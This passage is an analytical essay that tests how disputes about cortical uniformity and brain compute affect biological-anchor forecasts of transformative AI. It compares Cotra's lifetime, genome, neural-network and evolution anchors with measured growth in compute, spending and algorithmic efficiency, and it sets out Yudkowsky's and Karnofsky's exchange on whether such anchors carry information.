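DNA limits how much the inborn wiring of different areas can vary. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) compared the size of the genome with that of a complete wiring list. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10¹⁴ synapses takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ base pairs at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes. The list is therefore about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome, even if DNA encoded nothing else. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. It doesn't apply to the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses.

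The genome must therefore hold rules for growing connections, and one compact rule is to build the same module many times. Zador suspects that the bottleneck favours generic wiring rules, citing the similarity between visual and auditory cortex as an example. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts reusable modules rather than circuits built for single tasks. But copies don't have to stay identical. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) describes how evolution can duplicate a module and put the copy to a new use.

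The genomic bottleneck leaves room for cortical areas to be wired differently. Tasic and colleagues found 133 cell types in mouse cortex. A table of the chance of a connection from every type to every type, including itself, would have 133², or 17,689, entries. At 8 bits per entry, it would take up about 140,000 bits. One per cent of the human genome could hold more than 400 such tables, enough for hundreds of areas to have their own wiring. DNA doesn't store wiring as tables, and its usable capacity may be much lower. Still, the genome could encode the differences between areas that anatomists dispute, even though it is too small to specify the wiring of each neuron.

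Genome size isn't fixed either. Zador points out that the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as large as the human one, and suggests that a small genome may be an advantage because it forces evolution to find rules that generalise.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much skill a small genome can pass on. They trained a network with 636,010 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. To represent the genome, they used a set of much smaller networks, with about 2,000 parameters in total, and trained them to predict the strength of each connection in the large network from labels for the neurons it joined. Training alternated between the large network and the small ones. A large network generated from the small ones classified 94 per cent of new digits correctly with no further training, compared with about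 98 per cent for a fully trained one. With compression of about 1,000-fold, accuracy was still 79 per cent. A network for the video game BeamRider kept nearly all its skill at about 3,500-fold compression.

These compressions are far short of 600,000-fold, and the researchers used gradient descent, which is much more efficient than natural selection. But the digit experiment shows how a lifetime figure can undercount training compute. The generated network reached 94 per cent before any learning, so its lifetime compute was zero. The compute had gone into making the genome, which took 500 rounds of 10,000 images each. Those 5 million images were about four times the 1.2 million that an ordinary network saw in 20 passes through the training set.

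On the harder task of sorting colour photographs, the generated networks started well ahead of random ones but then learned at the same rate. An inborn head start and a good learning rule are therefore separable. Cortical areas could share one learning rule and still have different head starts. The claim of uniform computation would then be true, but the lifetime anchor would still be too low.

Cotra's genome anchor uses the same contrast between a small genome and a large brain. She kept the running compute of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and trials lasting 1 to 32 years, but set the parameter count at 7.5 × 10⁸, one for each byte of DNA, instead of 3 × 10¹⁴. She reasoned that evolution searched among small genomes that code for large brains, a much smaller space than all possible large brains. The genome anchor's median estimate of training compute is about 30,000 times lower than the long-horizon neural-network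 anchor's.

Uniform counts affect this estimate only through running compute. The number of bytes in the genome doesn't depend on the cortex, since mice and humans have genomes of essentially the same size. But a uniform cortex may take fewer of those bytes to describe. Using only a tenth of them would cut the number of tries by a factor of 10^0.8, or about six. A varied cortex would raise the estimate again, but no higher than the figure for the whole genome.

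Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design an architecture this compact, since each parameter would have to control millions of times more computation than in a normal network. She also noted that the anchor implied that training the model that learns video games quickly would have cost less than $3 million in 2020, yet nobody had done it. She found the anchor more convincing as a guess at how much of an ordinary network's training must consist of long tries.

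### The evolution anchor

For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated that the first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, and that the average one had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, running at about 10⁴ FLOP/s. Together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP every second, so the total is

10¹⁶ s × 10²⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

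Claims about cortical circuits do not enter this calculation, because nematodes have no cortex. Human brains contribute almost nothing to the total. Epoch AI estimates that about 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had used 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have used 10³⁵ FLOP together, a millionth of the total. Even if Carlsmith's figure for the brain were 1,000 times too low, correcting it would raise the total by only 0.1 per cent.

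If the cortex is varied and human abilities depend on many specialised structures, natural selection contributed more to those abilities than it would have with a uniform cortex. The evolution anchor, which estimates training compute from the computation performed by natural selection, would then deserve more weight.

Even so, there are good reasons to think engineers could do better than evolution. Cotra noted that natural populations are much larger than an efficient search would need, and that survival is a noisy measure of ability. AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft with about 10²³ FLOP, which by her estimate is less than evolution used in one second. Karnofsky calls the evolution anchor very conservative.

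The evolution anchor isn't a strict upper limit, however. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that the total covers only nervous systems, not the compute needed to simulate an environment for them to evolve in. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews such criticisms and proposes an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

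### A uniform cortex with evolved rewards

Even if every cortical area learned in the same way, that alone wouldn't justify the lifetime anchor, because other parts of the brain influence what the cortex learns. Adam Marblestone, who criticised cortical uniformity with Marcus and Dean in 2014, argues this in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. He endorses the outline of a theory by Byrnes that divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts life with little useful knowledge. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by the genes and sends the signals that train the learning system.

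These signals go well beyond food and warmth. Play is rewarding long before the skills it builds become useful, and human babies pay special attention to faces and voices. A squirrel and a person could therefore have similar cortex and learn very different things.

Some evidence fits this theory. Marblestone cites a 2023 survey of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate number of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as he would expect if evolution had put much of the brain's detail there. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the song of an older tutor, but these signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. This suggests that inborn training signals can be elaborate, but it doesn't show how much searching evolution did to find them. Marblestone says the details of the theory are far from validated.

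The raw lifetime figure covers the whole brain, so it includes the compute for running the steering system, but it leaves out the evolutionary search that produced that system. Developers could avoid repeating the search if they wrote good training signals themselves or got them from people. Cotra lists imitation of human experts and ratings from human overseers among the ways to replace long trials with short ones.

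In Open Philanthropy's *A lightly-edited email conversation*, Marblestone suggested that the cortex may look more uniform than it is because current brain maps are too coarse to show many of the ways biology can adjust circuits. Expert opinion offers little help, since only six of 135 neuroscientists replied to the questionnaire described in *Survey on cortical uniformity*.

### A varied cortex that nobody has to copy

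Even if cortical areas differ greatly in their inborn structure, developers may not need to reproduce those differences, because training can produce specialised parts of its own.

In a small-scale experiment, Shuvaev and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on photographs of things such as aeroplanes and cats, then transferred some of its layers to a new network that had to read house numbers. Compared with a network that started with random connections, the new network learned faster when it started with the first two layers and more slowly when it started with the last two. The same training method had made the early layers general and the late layers specific to the photographs.

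Zador argues that training an artificial network corresponds to both evolution and individual learning in animals. On this view, some of the compute behind GPT-3's 100 lifetimes of reading went into finding structure that a baby inherits, so the amount of reading isn't simply a sign of inefficiency. The neural-network anchors already include this compute, since Cotra based them on networks that start from scratch.

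Zador, however, wrote in 2019 that a machine able to do what people do would have to follow the brain's design principles, and that scaling up the methods of the time seemed unlikely to be enough. Later gains in language and mathematics came from transformers, a kind of network that, as Marblestone notes, owes little to the brain. These gains are strong evidence that developers can get at least some human abilities without copying the cortex's inborn structure or using anything close to evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP. Evidence for a varied cortex is therefore a better reason to move weight from the lifetime anchor to the neural-network anchors than to the evolution anchor.

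## How many years of forecast uncertainty does the dispute add?

Forecasters can turn an error in compute into an error in dates with one division. The predicted date is the year in which affordable effective compute, S(t) × P(t) × E(t), reaches the requirement C. Suppose that this product starts at A and grows by g orders of magnitude a year. It reaches C after

t = (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ A) / g years.

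If the compute estimate C is wrong by d orders of magnitude, the forecast date is wrong by d / g years, where g is the sum of the growth rates of spending, compute per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency, in orders of magnitude per year. An input that doubles every n years adds 0.301 / n to g.

The delay depends as much on g as on the size of the error. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* compares Moravec's brain estimate of 10¹³ with Cotra's 10¹⁵ and treats the difference as a delay of a few years. If growth came only from computing prices halving every 18 months, as in some versions of Moore's law, g would be 0.2 orders of magnitude per year, and two orders of magnitude would take ten years. At the growth rates of the 2020s, they take less than two years.

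### Assumed and measured growth

Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly to $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, depending on the anchor.

The measured rates for price and spending come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on November 5, 2026. The dashboard has no figure for algorithmic efficiency, so the table uses threefold growth a year. This is near the slow end of the three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, in which the compute needed for a given result halves every 6 to 8 months.

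| Input | Cotra's assumption from 2025 | Orders a year | Measured growth | Orders a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.32× a year | 0.12 | 1.49× a year | 0.17 |
| Spending on one run | 1.41× a year | 0.15 | 3.5× a year | 0.54 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.26× to 1.41× a year | 0.10 to 0.15 | about 3× a year | 0.48 |
| Total | about 2.5× a year | about 0.4 | about 15× a year | about 1.2 |

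An error of one order of magnitude moves the date by 2.5 years at Cotra's rates and by ten months at the measured ones. Other ways of combining the data narrow the gap. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, puts the assumed growth at 3.6-fold a year and the measured growth at 10.7-fold. The same error then moves the date by 1.8 years at the assumed rate and by one year at the measured rate. Cotra's doubling times after 2025 imply the slower figure in the table.

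The growth rate also determines the length of the whole forecast. On Cotra's assumptions, $1 billion in 2025 buys about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the compute xAI used for Grok 4. Her medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about eight orders of magnitude higher. Leaving aside any algorithmic gains before 2025, developers would close that gap in about 20 years if growth were 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and in less than seven years if it were 1.2 a year.

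Neither rate is likely to stay constant. Cotra capped spending on one training run at 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. Under her assumptions, spending would reach the cap in about 2042 if US output, about $21 trillion in 2020, grew 3 per cent a year. Spending could then grow only as fast as the economy, so g would fall to about 0.26 and an error of one order of magnitude would shift the forecast by nearly four years. Her median date of 2052 falls in this slower period.

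The measured rate could fall sooner. Epoch AI finds that the largest training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, runs will reach that limit around 2027. If they stopped lengthening, growth in training compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster.

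Chip production is a second limit on compute growth. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far increased their compute faster than the world has, but Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on total chip production once they hold a much larger share of the world's compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, or 0.40 orders of magnitude. If training compute slowed to that pace and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, g would be 0.88, and an error of one order of magnitude would shift the forecast by 1.1 years.

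### Illustration: errors in running compute

A forecaster who sampled an unrepresentative patch of cortex might misestimate the brain's running compute by roughly half an order of magnitude, a factor of about three. Assigning Spieler's model of a neuron to four-fifths of cortical neurons would produce an error of about two orders of magnitude.

Training compute rises in proportion to running compute in the lifetime and genome anchors, but in proportion to running compute raised to the power of 1.8 in the neural-network anchors. The evolution anchor hardly changes with running compute.

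| Error in running compute | Anchors | Error in training compute | Shift at 0.4 orders a year | Shift at 1.2 orders a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an order | Lifetime, genome | 0.5 orders | 1.3 years | 0.4 years |
| Half an order | Neural network | 0.9 orders | 2.3 years | 0.8 years |
| Two orders | Lifetime, genome | 2 orders | 5 years | 1.7 years |
| Two orders | Neural network | 3.6 orders | 9 years | 3 years |

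These shifts assume that the error is real and nothing offsets it. The possibility of an error widens the forecast by much less, because a threefold sampling error widens Carlsmith's range only from 4 orders of magnitude to 4.1. Under the neural-network anchors, the extra width becomes 0.2 orders of magnitude of training compute, which is six months at Cotra's rates and two months at the measured rates. Under the same anchors, the full range for running compute spans 18 years at Cotra's rates and 6 years at the measured rates.

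### Illustration: moving weight between anchors

The claim that computation is uniform across the cortex affects the forecast by changing the weights on the anchors. Suppose new evidence for a common learning rule leads a forecaster to move all ten percentage points from the evolution anchor to the lifetime anchor. A forecaster who started with Cotra's 5 per cent on the lifetime anchor could raise it to 15 only if they had previously given a uniform cortex at most a one-in-three chance.

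The opposite move is smaller because the lifetime anchor has a weight of only five points. The table shows cumulative weights, from the lowest compute requirement to the highest.

| Anchor | Cotra's weights, cumulative | Ten points from evolution to lifetime | Five points from lifetime to evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Short horizon | 25% | 35% | 20% |
| Genome | 35% | 45% | 30% |
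| Medium horizon | 65% | 75% | 60% |
| Long horizon | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| Evolution | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| More than evolution | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The median is the point where the running total passes 50 per cent, and in all three columns it falls within the medium-horizon anchor. If each anchor stood for a single number, the median would be the same in every column.

The medium horizon covers tries lasting from about 17 minutes to 12 days, a range of three orders of magnitude. Spreading its 30 points evenly over that range, from 10³³ to 10³⁶ FLOP, gives ten points to each order. With Cotra's weights, the cumulative total reaches 50 per cent halfway through the range, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The move towards the lifetime anchor shifts that point to a sixth of the way through, at 3 × 10³³ FLOP, one order lower. The move towards evolution shifts it to two-thirds of the way through, at 10³⁵ FLOP,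 half an order higher.

The first move therefore brings the date forward by 2.5 years at Cotra's rates, or by ten months at the measured rates. The second delays it by 15 months at Cotra's rates, or by five months at the measured rates. In the 2040s, with spending at its cap, the first move would bring the date forward by nearly four years.

An earlier Astral Codex Ten article tested a larger set of changes to Cotra's spreadsheet. It gave no weight to the genome anchor and 20 per cent to each of the other five, assumed that the economy would grow and compute prices would fall more slowly, cut the spending cap to a tenth, and let algorithms improve faster. The median date moved from 2052 to about 2065. With five equal weights, the cumulative probability still reaches 50 per cent in the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, so the median compute requirement is the same as Cotra's. This suggests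 that almost all of the 13-year delay came from the growth inputs.

Both effects can apply at once. In the worst case for someone using Cotra's estimates, a common learning rule lowers the median by one order of magnitude and a threefold overcount of synapses lowers it by another 0.9. Together they bring the date forward by about five years at her rates, or 19 months at the measured rates. A varied cortex and a threefold undercount would instead raise the median by 1.4 orders, delaying the date by 3.5 years at her rates, or 14 months at the measured rates.

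### Larger uncertainties

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra's combined distribution for the compute requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that she spent most of her time on it and relatively little on the growth rates. The dispute about the cortex affects the distribution but not the growth rates.

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely, partly because researchers measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size stay fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an AI risk research institute, finds 16-fold to 60-fold. It tracks the least compute any developer has used to reach a given level of ability, and includes gains from the later stages of training. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives a best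 guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. With training compute growing fivefold a year, developers would close a gap of eight orders of magnitude in 8 years at the bottom of his interval and in 3.3 years at the top.

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress also affects estimates of where developers stand today. Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 methods, so a forecaster in 2026 has to convert present compute into its 2020 equivalent. Six years of progress at threefold a year raises that figure by 2.9 orders of magnitude, and six years at tenfold raises it by six. The difference is about three orders, roughly six times the error from a badly chosen patch of cortex.

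Spending is easier to measure but hard to project. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported on November 18, 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These figures cover all of the companies' compute spending, not only spending on their largest training runs. Forecasters have misjudged such trends before. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* ran Cotra's model with price and spending forecasts from participants in a tournament on existential risk who had strong forecasting records. With these inputs, the model gave about a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070, whereas Cotra's own estimate was a 50 per cent chance by 2052.

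Finally, forecasters may be predicting different events. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. Karnofsky instead asks whether AI can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. One of these might happen years before the other.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy gives a rough idea of how much the choice could matter. He guesses that AI able to do all economically valuable tasks needs four orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI able to do 20 per cent of them. That increase would take ten years at Cotra's rates and 3.3 years at the measured rates. His own model gives a median of three years, because investment rises and AI speeds up research.

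The next table ranks these uncertainties by their effect in years at the measured rates. Spending and algorithms change g, so their effect is the difference in the time needed to close a gap of eight orders of magnitude.

| Source of uncertainty | Range compared | Years at Cotra's rates | Years at measured rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of anchor | Medians from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP | 33 | 11 |
| Algorithmic progress | Cotra's rate or 3× a year; 2× or 50× a year at measured rates | 9 | 5 |
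| Definition of transformative AI | AI that does 20% or 100% of tasks | 10 | 3 |
| FLOP per synaptic event | 1 to 100, through the neural-network anchors | 9 | 3 |
| Spending | Doubling every two years or 3.5× a year; training compute growing 5× or 2.5× a year at measured rates | 10 | 2 |
| Uniform computation | Ten points of weight moved to the lifetime anchor | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Uniform counts | Threefold error, through the neural-network anchors | 2.3 | 0.8 |

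The two parts of the cortical dispute add the fewest years of uncertainty at either set of rates. The years in the row for uniform computation are also a small part of those in the first row, because the dispute is one of several reasons to prefer one anchor to another. A much larger shift in weight between anchors would add more years, but to justify it, the evidence on cortical areas would have to settle more than whether they share a learning rule.

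### Calculations, judgements and shared errors

The years in these tables are calculated, and readers can recalculate them with other inputs. The growth rates for price, spending and training compute are measured, with moderate error. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for training compute is fourfold to sixfold a year, which moves g by only about 0.1. Most of the ranges are judgements, including Cotra's weights, Carlsmith's limits on the FLOP per synaptic event and Davidson's four orders of magnitude. The ten points of weight are an illustrative assumption. A gap of a year or two between rows means little because the ranges are of different kinds. The anchor row compares the two most extreme medians, while the range for algorithmic progress is an 80 per cent interval.

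A forecaster also can't combine the rows as if they were independent, because an error in the estimate of the brain's running compute shifts the lifetime, genome and neural-network anchors in the same direction. These anchors hold 80 per cent of the weight, so averaging doesn't cancel the error as it would if each anchor had its own.

Spending and algorithmic progress are probably correlated too. Earlier research found that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations of that period at small scale and could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding estimates for other innovations. Much of the rest seems to depend on the scale of training. In one of their comparisons, a transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older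 kind of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶.

If larger runs produce much of the measured algorithmic progress, slower growth in spending would also slow that progress. If growth in training compute fell to 2.5-fold a year, the eight-order-of-magnitude gap would take 9.1 years to close instead of 6.7. If algorithmic progress also fell to twofold a year, it would take 11.4 years.

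The definition of transformative AI may be correlated with the choice of anchor. Epoch AI suspected in its 2022 summary that Cotra would have used the same anchors with a somewhat different definition. But a forecaster who lowers the threshold to AI that does a fifth of all tasks has good reason to put more weight on the short-horizon anchor, because many of those tasks need only short attempts. Treating the definition and the anchor as independent errors would count part of the same uncertainty twice.

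Discovering a common learning rule in the cortex would make the lifetime anchor more plausible, and it would also speed up algorithmic progress if researchers learned to copy the rule. A forecaster who raised both the anchor's weight and the forecast rate of algorithmic progress because of this discovery would risk counting the same efficiency gain twice, since the lifetime anchor already assumes that a machine can learn about as efficiently as a person.

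## Do anchors tied to neural structure still carry information?

Forecasters can calculate how many years an error in a brain-based compute estimate adds to a forecast, but only by assuming that such estimates bear on how much compute engineers will need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who co-founded MIRI, thinks they have almost no bearing on it.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, says the arrival date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute the job takes at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. The brain is a single data point for the third, and evolution reached its design by methods unlike an engineer's.

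Yudkowsky uses energy as a comparison. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing computations sounds more sensible only because people know so little about how brains or future AI systems use them. In his words, "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock".

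He also expects engineers to need fewer operations than the brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does in a fraction of a second has to finish in about 100 sequential steps, with huge numbers of neurons working in parallel. A chip can do a billion sequential steps each second. It can imitate 1,000 parallel operations by doing them one at a time, but a parallel machine can't always speed up a task in which each step depends on the one before.

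His other reason is weaker. He estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, and he expects its software to be wasteful too. But that figure measures energy per operation, so it is little evidence of how many operations a mind needs.

If knowledge of how to build minds only grows, the compute needed can only fall, so an estimate that assumes no such knowledge will usually be too high. Yudkowsky's example is an estimate from about 2006 that evolution had used around 10⁴³ operations. The estimate appealed because rerunning evolution requires no idea of how to design a mind. He therefore objects to centring a forecast distribution on such an estimate, which treats it as equally likely to be too high or too low.

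Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's assumption about algorithms against the past. If better methods only halve the compute requirement every two to three years, researchers using methods from before the transformer should have been able to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about twice its compute. He did not believe they could have. The small-scale test by Gundlach and colleagues, in which an older network needed up to 26 times as much compute as a transformer, suggests he was right.

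### Anchors as loose bounds

Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken a bound for a prediction. Cotra had calculated when developers could afford one brute-force route to transformative AI. If a cheaper route exists, somebody will probably take it first, so the calculated date is a soft upper limit. Cotra had similarly expected her model's dates to be too early in the short run, when developers might lack data or testing, and too late in the long run, when they would probably have found another route.

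Karnofsky also thought the comparison with watts left out what makes compute useful. He would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if systems had reached insect-like abilities at roughly insect-like power, and if there were no better measure. Compute comes much closer to meeting those conditions. He thought it reasonable to assume that human engineers can use computation at least as intelligently as natural selection did, and an upper limit based on evolution requires only that assumption.

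A bound of this kind still fails if the brute-force route doesn't work. In 2021, Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up copy of the GPT design would stall not far beyond GPT-3. Developers never tested exactly that, because they changed the design and added reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. But larger training runs kept producing better models for years afterwards, so the assumption behind the bound looks stronger now than it did then.

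Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagreed about what the 2050s median showed. Yudkowsky cited a half-joking law, attributed to the writer Charles Platt, that forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years away, as Cotra's 2020 report did. Karnofsky answered that the method didn't force anyone to a particular date, since his own median was 40 years and other readers of the report had arrived at 15 or less.

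### What went wrong with the 2050s median

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed Cotra's forecast in February 2026. He credits her with seeing that progress would come from more and more compute, and with roughly predicting how much developers would spend and what compute would cost. But by then most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and in 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. Her original report gave only a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, according to an earlier Astral Codex Ten article.

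Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, which turned out to be about threefold a year instead of about 1.3-fold. Cotra had relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained several image-recognition networks and found that a 2019 network needed 44 times less compute than the 2012 network AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. The compute needed had halved every 16 months on average. Cotra assumed a slower rate than this, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for a simple benchmark but not for a transformative system that didn't yet exist.

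Alexander thinks she adjusted in the wrong direction, because researchers had already found most of the savings on the easy task of matching AlexNet and had more left to find on harder tasks. Hernandez and Brown had measured some harder tasks, mostly with transformers, and found halving times from 25 days to six months.

Another explanation is that any forecaster in 2020 would have adjusted the inputs until the date looked respectable. Alexander took this possibility seriously but came to think it less likely, because Cotra had almost no other systematic study of algorithmic progress to use. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, instead criticised the model's form, because treating the rates for algorithms and prices as fixed numbers hid how much the result depended on them.

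Alexander argues that the brain figures did not cause the error, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel. Keeping only the brain-sized network with tries lasting hours to days gives nearly the same date. He also cites John Crox's 2025 analysis of Davidson's 2023 model. The model originally gave a median of 2043, but it gave 2030 when Crox replaced its growth rates with Epoch AI's figures.

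This shows that the growth rates alone could account for the error. It doesn't show that the brain figures were right, because 2030 matches other people's forecasts, and transformative AI hasn't arrived yet. Even its arrival in 2030 might not settle which anchor was right, because the answer would depend on how fast algorithms had improved. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods if algorithms had improved threefold a year. If effective compute then grew 10.7-fold a year, Epoch AI's figure in Alexander's review, the largest run in 2030 would be equivalent to about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP, close to Cotra's medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴. If algorithms had instead improved tenfold a year from 2020 to 2030, the same run would be equivalent to about 3 × 10³⁹ FLOP, which is above her long-horizon median.

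### The missing starting point

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's review, raised a different problem, which Alexander highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated that AI algorithms in 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. She based this partly on comparisons between technology and nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of Nvidia's V100 chip with the brain's. Schneider-Joseph objected that these comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

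If algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumes, they gain 2.4 orders of magnitude in 20 years. A gap of 2.5 orders in 2020 would have been about 5 in 2000 and would almost vanish by 2040. If efficiency instead triples every year, the gap would change by 9.5 orders in 20 years. A method that gives 2.5 at every date can be right in only one short period, and we can't identify that period from data on kidneys and leaves.

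In Cotra's defence, she also compared AI systems with animals that have similar numbers of neurons, and that comparison changes as software improves. But it depends on judging whether a program that plays video games is as impressive as a bee or a mouse. Alexander asked his readers whether everyone had missed the point.

The gap matters more than the dispute over cortical counts. It enters the forecast in the same way as the brain's running compute, so a tenfold error in either shifts the lifetime anchor tenfold. Anatomists can reduce the error in running compute by counting more cells, but this doesn't reduce the error in the gap.

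### Frontier training runs against the anchors

Epoch AI estimates that the first model to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Its estimates for Anthropic's models from the same year are 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, speculatively, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4.

More recent models haven't necessarily used more compute. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, often much less (reported in Chinese by 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). backslashN wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish said only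 "most".

The next table converts these figures into FLOP with 2020 methods, the unit of Cotra's anchors. The conversion assumes five years of algorithmic progress for the 2025 models and six for the 2026 models.

| Model | FLOP used | Worth in 2020 methods, at 3× a year | Worth in 2020 methods, at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁸ | 1.5 × 10³¹ |
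| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 7 × 10²⁸ | under 10³² |

Without any conversion, all these runs used less compute than the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ FLOP. Grok 4 used a twentieth of that median, but about 500 times the raw figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for one human lifetime. Converted to 2020 methods, Grok 4's compute is above the lifetime median at either rate of progress. At the faster rate it is also above the short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP, though still well below the genome and medium-horizon medians.

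Economic growth has not become ten times faster, so none of these models is transformative by Cotra's definition. A forecaster who accepts the slower rate can therefore drop the lifetime anchor. Redistributing its 5 per cent weight proportionally among the other anchors raises the median requirement by a quarter of an order of magnitude, which delays the date by about three months. A forecaster who accepts the faster rate can also drop the short-horizon anchor. The median then rises by 1.25 orders of magnitude, which delays the date by about ten months if the largest runs keep using 3.6 times more compute each year. Six years of record-breaking training runs have tested at most the bottom quarter of Cotra's distribution.

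Developers will soon be able to test more. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 runs of that size a month by the end of 2027. If one such run takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the site could do about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months, four times the lifetime median even without better algorithms.

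McCandlish's figures suggest that developers may not choose to use it on one run. If Claude models that used under 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier in 2026, they did so about a year after Grok 4 with less than a fifth of its compute. Some of that gap may come from differences between the two companies, but it supports Yudkowsky's view that the compute requirement changes over time. More compute still seems to help. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos might come from an unusually large increase in training compute.

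### Did the way AI uses compute change?

Yudkowsky had predicted that developers would reach human-level AI by using compute in a way Cotra's model didn't describe. Alexander looked for such a shift and found one candidate since 2020, the reasoning models of 2024, which use much more compute to work through a problem before answering. He thought this change was too small to be the kind Yudkowsky meant and probably did little to make Cotra's date wrong.

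Yudkowsky disagreed. He had meant that even a modest change within deep learning would spoil the calculation, and he counted both reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning and extra computation at the time of use as such changes.

Measurements of ability support him on the size of the change. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. An anchor stated only in training FLOP leaves out the compute a model uses after training. Counting the gain as algorithmic progress, as Alexander in effect does, would make the anchor's accuracy depend on a correction unrelated to brains.

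### Mathematics before vision

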